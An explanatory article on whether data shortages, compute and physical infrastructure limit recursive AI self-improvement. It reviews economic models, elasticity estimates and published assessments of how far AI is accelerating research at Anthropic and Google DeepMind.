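# Data collection and physical infrastructure as bottlenecks on recursive AI improvement

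## What is recursive AI improvement, and what might it have to wait for?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more with building the next ones. The leading AI companies already use their models for a large part of the programming and testing that goes into new models, and some forecasters expect this loop to speed up sharply within a few years. Whether it can depends partly on how good the methods get, but it may also depend on things that take longer to produce, such as chips, power supplies, laboratories, robots, and data about work that nobody has yet recorded.

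People use the term in different ways. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for the end point, a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. The wider sense is more useful for studying bottlenecks, since a loop can run short of something it needs long before AI does all of the research.

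### How companies build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Building one starts with pretraining. A neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. This produces a model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any particular task.

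Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to complete tasks. Engineers build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The model practises in them and earns a reward for success. One environment might contain a broken program and the tests that a repair must pass. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article, compares these environments to video games that a model can play through billions of times. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training this way. Training has more stages than these two, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out, but these two use most of the data.

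A company still has to choose which network design, mixture of texts and rewards to use. It chooses by training many trial models and comparing them, and this takes most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The rest was experimental compute, spent on training that did not directly shape a public product.

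Successful experiments yield algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same capability with less computing power or less data. Anthropic calls such a gain a "compute multiplier" in the investor video for its stock market listing, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that needed 100 units of computing needs only 25, or the company can use the full 100 on a model that would previously have needed 400. The multipliers compound over the years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

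### Where AI already does the work

Epoch AI, a research institute, sorts the work of a frontier laboratory into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and breaks these down into more than sixty tasks. AI has taken on some of these tasks faster than others. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also tests every new model on the same exercise, in which the model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

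AI systems are less reliable at choosing what is worth doing. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a research session off course, and asked various models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar limits in the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out many-step jobs on a computer. More than half of the successful jobs that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

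In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks that share and how the company divides its computing power.

### From Good's argument to current forecasts

The idea is much older than the practice. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

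Ray Solomonoff, another early theorist of AI, quantified the argument in a 1985 model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells. The model assumes that computing speed doubles in two years and that the researchers responsible are programs running on those same computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, but the model also leaves out the time it takes to manufacture faster chips for each doubling, which does not halve just because the researchers think twice as fast.

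Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, emphasised software. He argued that an AI could rewrite the code that does its thinking, which humans have never been able to do with their brains. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how sudden the result would be. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky wanted each side to draw its expected returns as an explicit curve that could be tested against history. Economists have since taken up much of that programme.

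Current forecasts focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability while the stock of chips grows little. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. In the fastest scenarios, AI begins to transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement.

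### What the bottleneck thesis claims

AI algorithms turn computing power and data into capability. A better algorithm needs less of each, but it still needs some. Economists call inputs complementary when more of one helps little without more of the other. For example, if a company has no recordings of how technicians run a chip factory, a learning method that needs a tenth as many recordings is of little use for that job until somebody makes the first ones.

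The bottleneck thesis is that at some point better algorithms stop helping until people gather data or build equipment, and that faster thinking does little to shorten that work. How much this matters depends on which improvement loop it interrupts. An AI that rewrites its own harness (the prompts, tools and memory around the model) may need no new equipment, but one that improves the machines for making chips has to wait for those machines to be built. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around a loop its generation time, and proves that if this time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gain per trip. A physical step that nobody can hurry would set such a minimum, though capability could still grow faster than exponentially.

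People who say that recursive AI improvement faces bottlenecks may mean that the loop will stop, that it will slow down, or that it will continue but its effects outside the loop will be delayed. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

If the loop stops, each round of improvement yields less than the last, and progress settles to whatever pace new chips and other outside inputs allow. Anthropic describes such a future, limited by chip fabrication, the electricity grid or the links between chips, but thinks it unlikely. Forethought, a research organisation that expects a fast acceleration, concedes in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that this could happen in one way. Some algorithmic advances work better when a company trains with more computing power and data. With the stock of chips nearly fixed, such advances would come more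 slowly, perhaps slowly enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

A shortage of data can slow AI improvement without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months, and a shortage of data adds half to each, so that they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The sequence takes ten and a half months longer, but each step is still shorter than the one before. Forethought argues that data shortages work roughly like this, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. This argument assumes that the proportional delay stays about the same from step to step. If data became harder to get with each generation, the second and third steps might take as long as the first, and progress would no longer accelerate. A loop is self-sustaining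 if it keeps speeding up while outside inputs stay fixed. Whether it does depends on how strongly each gain in capability raises the next.

The claim about delay is that the AI research loop can speed up unimpeded, while hospitals and building sites change later. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the wider economy. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into better algorithms, so AI progress can accelerate for some time without much effect on the economy. Some of the delay is hard to dispute because, as Anthropic observes, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But AI research also depends on the wider economy, because AI companies pay for chips and data out of revenue, and revenue depends on usefulness to customers. Cunningham and colleagues model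 this as a second set of feedback loops. A long enough delay outside AI research would therefore slow the growth in chips and data available to it.

Much of the public dispute is about how long the slowdown would last. Transformer reports that Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects AI to overcome the data problem quickly, while Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, expects the problem to prolong the process by several years.

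### Three kinds of missing data, and when each would matter

Forethought distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A company lacks quantity when it has too few examples of a kind it already holds, as when it has used all of Wikipedia and wants more articles like those. It lacks quality when its examples show the right skill at too low a level. For instance, it might have plenty of solved mathematics problems but few expert solutions that show every step of a hard problem. It lacks coverage when its data doesn't show a skill at all. A model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one.

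Synthetic data, generated by an AI system or a simulator, is most promising for increasing the quantity of data, because a model can produce more examples of what it has already learned. It can also raise quality where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. It helps least with coverage. Sceptics quoted by Transformer point out that a model that does not understand a messy workplace cannot write realistic records of one.

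When a shortage occurs matters as much as what is in short supply. Forethought expects AI progress to pass through three phases, and a shortage could hold up any of them. In the first, companies automate AI research until a company's AIs alone would make about as much progress as its human researchers alone. Code is abundant at this stage, but data that shows good judgement about which experiments to run is much scarcer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that models improve by training on their own output where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, but that the method degrades where they can't.

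The second phase is the acceleration itself. An AI company has an advantage here that it has nowhere else, because the work it wants its models to learn happens in its own offices and on its own machines. But AI will be inventing techniques that no human has written about, so existing tutorials and code will lose some of their value. In the third phase, AI spreads to other work, and coverage becomes the main worry, since a model developed for AI research may have seen very little of what nurses, electricians or tax officials do.

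### The physical things at stake

Chips and electricity matter in every phase, because each experiment uses them. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Laboratories matter wherever finding the needed facts requires new experiments, as with new drugs or materials. Sensors, including cameras that workers wear, turn physical activity into training data. Robots record what happens when a machine tries to grip or carry something, and AI needs them to do most manual work, however well it understands the job.

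Workplaces differ from the other items on the list because most of them already exist and many already keep detailed records. AI companies lack permission to use those records. For many firms, the records are a competitive advantage, and according to Forethought, AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

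## When does one scarce input hold back the whole process?

A shortage of data or computing power does less harm if researchers can compensate for it. A laboratory with too few chips can plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them, and one with too few recordings of a task can look for a method that learns more from each recording. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other input is added. If it is 1 or above, there is no such limit, though progress may still be slow.

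### A thousand times more research labour

The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. With research labour L, data D and equal weights on the two, output Y is

Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ D^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(L × D). Start with labour, data and output all equal to 1, then hold data fixed and multiply labour by 1,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output comes to 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or just under 2. At an elasticity of 1 it is √1,000, about 32. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output is (15.8 + 0.5)², about 266.

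| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The elasticity matters much more after a thousandfold increase in labor than after a tenfold one, so a company that has only begun to add AI workers can't easily tell from its own progress whether it will hit a ceiling. The height of the ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, lowering data's weight from one half to one tenth would raise the ceiling from 2 to 10.

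The argument is simpler in terms of time. Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments and 40% on thinking and programming. If AI makes the thinking and programming instant, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it goes only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It is the same production function with an elasticity of 0.5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because the times of consecutive steps add up.

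This calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same, but better thinking might reduce the number a project needs. If AI also cut the waiting by three quarters, the project would go 6.7 times faster. But some experiments take a week no matter how well people plan them. If each new generation of AI needs at least one such experiment, the loop has a minimum generation time of the kind that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* analyses.

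### Davidson's reply to the factory estimates

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. Most of the debate has been about labour and computing power, partly because hardly anyone has estimated what AI companies spend on data. Researchers at Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argued that if AI research is similar, an acceleration driven only by software would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

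According to Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), economists' estimates for various industries would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company added. Davidson gives several reasons to think the true ceiling is higher, or that there isn't one.

Davidson questions whether factory estimates of how easily labour can replace capital apply to automated AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automated research would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good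 as its best one. Economists also find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. That takes people years or decades, but Davidson suggests fast-thinking AIs might do it in days or weeks.

Davidson also questions whether the scarce input is fixed. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. If such experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress would have slowed,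 and it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, since AI companies were hiring rapidly in the same years and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments.

Davidson's last argument is that the production function assumes progress stops if any input does, while AI research may have several routes to the same goal. Small experiments might predict large ones well enough, or better prompts and tools might get far more out of existing models. A company needs only one of these routes to work. He settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could multiply their effective training compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 within a year without new hardware.

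He thinks the exact value within that range matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table above, an elasticity of 0.83 already gives less than a third of the output that an elasticity of 1 does when research labour has grown 1,000-fold.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to replace the factory number with one from AI companies. It uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should have responded by buying much more computing per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have barely changed the mix.

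In the baseline model, the companies did change their mix of computing power and labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimate in this model is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

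The two models are different interpretations of the fact that AI companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If what they were buying got cheaper, the growing share means they were choosing it over labour, but if it got more expensive, the growing share means they couldn't do without it.

The answer decides whether a software intelligence explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model. The model has three other numbers: φ says how much existing algorithms help in finding the next improvement, λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and γ is the weight on computing power. Once AI can replace researchers, growth becomes explosive if

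- φ > 1, when the elasticity is below 1;
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when it is exactly 1;
- φ + λ > 1, when it is above 1.

If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, for example, the three totals are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so progress explodes if labour and computing power are substitutes and fizzles otherwise. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. These conditions apply to the long run, however. An elasticity a little below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but the pace can still rise many times over before it reaches the ceiling.

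Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The baseline model has better price data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that model were right. For the second model, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments each company could run is therefore constant by assumption, although it is the input whose effect they wanted to measure. The ratio is also doubtful, given the later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year. A constant error wouldn't affect either estimate, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

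### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the elasticity directly. An AI company could randomly vary how much research labour and experimental compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. An even cheaper option would be for the company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

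The survey would be easy to run, but doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to tell the cases apart. With equal weights, it raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. With ten times the labour, the gains are 80%, 220% and 330%. An experiment with AI agents could vary labour at least tenfold, so it is the most promising of the three. However, it would measure the elasticity for the agents' labour, and agents may be worse than people at choosing which experiments to run.

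Data needs a different test, because it may not be a fixed input. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for a study that compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with network designs from the same years. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields, so the result is weak support for a data bottleneck. In the production function, more labour also raises D. This applies to text that people have already written. Filtering can't supply recordings that were never made, so the study is little evidence about data coverage.

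### The acceleration condition

A ceiling far above today's pace would matter little if the loop were too weak to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop has to be. Their unit is the ordinary elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for the speed at which it improves, and C for AI capability. With human labour and computing power held fixed, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating if

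ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The term ε(Ȧ, A) measures the self-feedback loop. Existing algorithms can make the next improvement easier, by giving researchers tools and ideas, or harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones. This number is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find it well below 1. Traditional industries have therefore needed ever more researchers to keep improving at a steady rate.

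The product ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) is the core loop, which exists only because AI helps with AI research. ε(C, A) measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and ε(Ȧ, C) measures how much research speeds up when capability rises. They are multiplied because, in this loop, one improvement affects the next only through both steps. If the self-feedback loop is 0.4, ε(C, A) is 0.5 and ε(Ȧ, C) is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If capability helps research more, raising ε(Ȧ, C) to 1.4, the total is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and growth speeds up.

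The threshold is 1 because if efficiency and the monthly improvement both rise by 1%, the improvement is the same percentage of a larger total, and growth is exponential. The growth rate goes up only if the improvement rises by more than 1%. Progress still continues when the total is below 1, and with more chips and more people each year it can continue at a steady rate for a long time.

Scarce inputs lower these numbers over time. A shortage of human judgement or experimental compute weakens the step from capability to research, and a shortage of data or training compute limits how much better algorithms can add to capability. If labour and computing power are complements, the strength of the core loop falls towards zero as AI labour becomes abundant. Only the self-feedback loop then remains, which is why Whitfill and Wu's condition in that case is φ > 1.

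AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total only falls by about half because the other step is unchanged, just as instant thinking barely shortens a project full of experiments. Some steps also have natural limits. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails.

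### Is the loop strong enough now?

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they measure as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, so they set this factor to 1. The second is the effect of algorithms on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which makes the second factor 6.5.

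The remaining factor, how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. So each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

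The margin between the 9% estimate and the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If progress is tenfold, the return to research roughly doubles, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. The growth of research effort is just as uncertain, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run their own research agents. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 32%.

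The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI was changing quickly. If the first eight points had added nothing, each of the last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a slightly better model than others would directly measure the current gain. Cunningham and colleagues include such a trial in their requests to AI companies.

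Treating chips and algorithms as interchangeable is also a simplification, since some algorithmic advances help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, after which only more chips help. But perhaps researchers found algorithms that need large runs because their companies kept buying chips. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that do more with small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

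### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own calibration puts the shortfall at less than a factor of two. In their formula, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that those 16 points had sped up research by only about 1.3 to 1.6 times, instead of fourfold. So how much one believes engineers' reports about their own productivity could explain the entire gap between the two estimates.

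Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the rest of Naam's case, which is that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and that there is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating. Naam also doubts, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), that running large numbers of agents in parallel would help dramatically.

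An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, supports him on diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but had nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% speedup. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and newer agents may get further.

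Naam's claim that progress isn't accelerating is more doubtful. Whether a curve fitted to past scores bends upward depends on the scores used. Naam uses the public Epoch index. METR studied Anthropic's internal version, along with non-public data, and found an acceleration in late 2025 that faster growth in training compute did not explain. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Smith points out that outsiders can't check this.

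The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion between the two. By Smith's account, they find that progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last, so ideas are probably getting harder to find. Progress can accelerate despite these rising costs if spending grows fast enough. That would weaken forecasts of an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but progress could still be rapid while money keeps coming in.

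Every estimate of this kind, including the 9%, relies on curves that mostly describe years when people did nearly all of the research. If the effect of AI on research rises with its capability, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, a curve through those years will underestimate that effect. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

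### Faster AI research without faster everything else

Even if the loop becomes strong enough, the acceleration condition covers only the narrow capabilities that help improve AI algorithms. To test whether broad capabilities would also accelerate, Cunningham and colleagues add a term that economists call a superelasticity. It measures whether each improvement in algorithms adds proportionally more or less to broad capabilities than the one before. If the loop's total is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3, the sum for broad capabilities is 0.9, so AI research speeds up while progress in broad capabilities slows down.

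The superelasticity could be negative if ordinary training is enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data holds it back in other work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. On existing benchmarks, the superelasticity looks close to zero, because capability has risen steadily with each multiplication of computing power. But benchmarks consist largely of tasks with checkable answers, so they may not show the slowdown that the model describes.

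Patel expects the split to close quickly. He argues that advances in learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at writing and generating images. He concedes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But he expects that AI specialised in AI research would make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be more general.

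Cunningham and colleagues allow for such spillovers. A narrow system might discover a much more sample-efficient algorithm that can keep learning on the job, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The disagreement is therefore largely over whether AI research alone will produce such an algorithm.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Even broad capabilities may take a long time to change the economy. The economist Charles Jones explains the delay with "weak links", essential tasks in a production process where failing at one greatly reduces the value of the others. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because a person still has to decide which matrix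 to invert, even though a computer can invert it very quickly.

This is again an elasticity below 1, but between tasks instead of between labour and data. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so in a weak-link economy even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Large gains arrive once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks, because until then the remaining tasks limit total output. Harm can come sooner because, as Jones notes, breaking one link can be enough. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help somebody attack the financial system.

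Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to US history. They find that machine productivity at any given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. The gains from automation have therefore come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. Some of their projections are modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

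Their fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, reaches growth of 13% a year by 2040. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, largely because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. The weak-links argument implies that the last tasks to be automated will set the pace, but it doesn't predict how soon machines will be able to do them. Jones assumes that automating physical tasks will take advanced robots as well as AI.

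## Is a shortage of data slowing the automation of AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

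The result depends on how the scores are analysed. Other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A separate indicator supports the main estimate. Anthropic told the public in August that its speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but METR calculated 1.97 from a figure in the private version of the same document, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

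Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be strong evidence against a serious data shortage if outsiders could examine the analysis behind it. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't tell what METR learned about data. A shortage can also limit progress that is still speeding up. For example, Anthropic might have gone three times as fast instead of twice if it had had all the data it wanted.

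### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

Anthropic's figure of 26% for the research that Claude "leads" comes from a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the share was below 1% in February, that Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and that it does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

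If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it, so the rise from 1% to 26% in six months doesn't show that research became 26 times more automated. Another limitation is that the model rated its own work. METR's staff concluded that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic told them of "signs of life".

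Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) describes the evidence behind Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

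Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may do a lot of work just to keep the pace steady. But the two companies differ, so it is risky to treat Anthropic's doubling as the pace of the whole industry.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times the research labour. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute did not start growing faster, so algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, labour had to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster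 progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's figure follows from assumed weights and the other is self-reported. A more cautious estimate is based on the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa (2026) adds that others at METR disagree.

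If the tenfold estimate is roughly right, most of the extra labour is running into some limit. Cotra attributes the loss to limited experimental compute and to ideas getting harder to find. Her calculation doesn't treat data separately, so a data shortage could be part of either. Human attention may also be a limit, since The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

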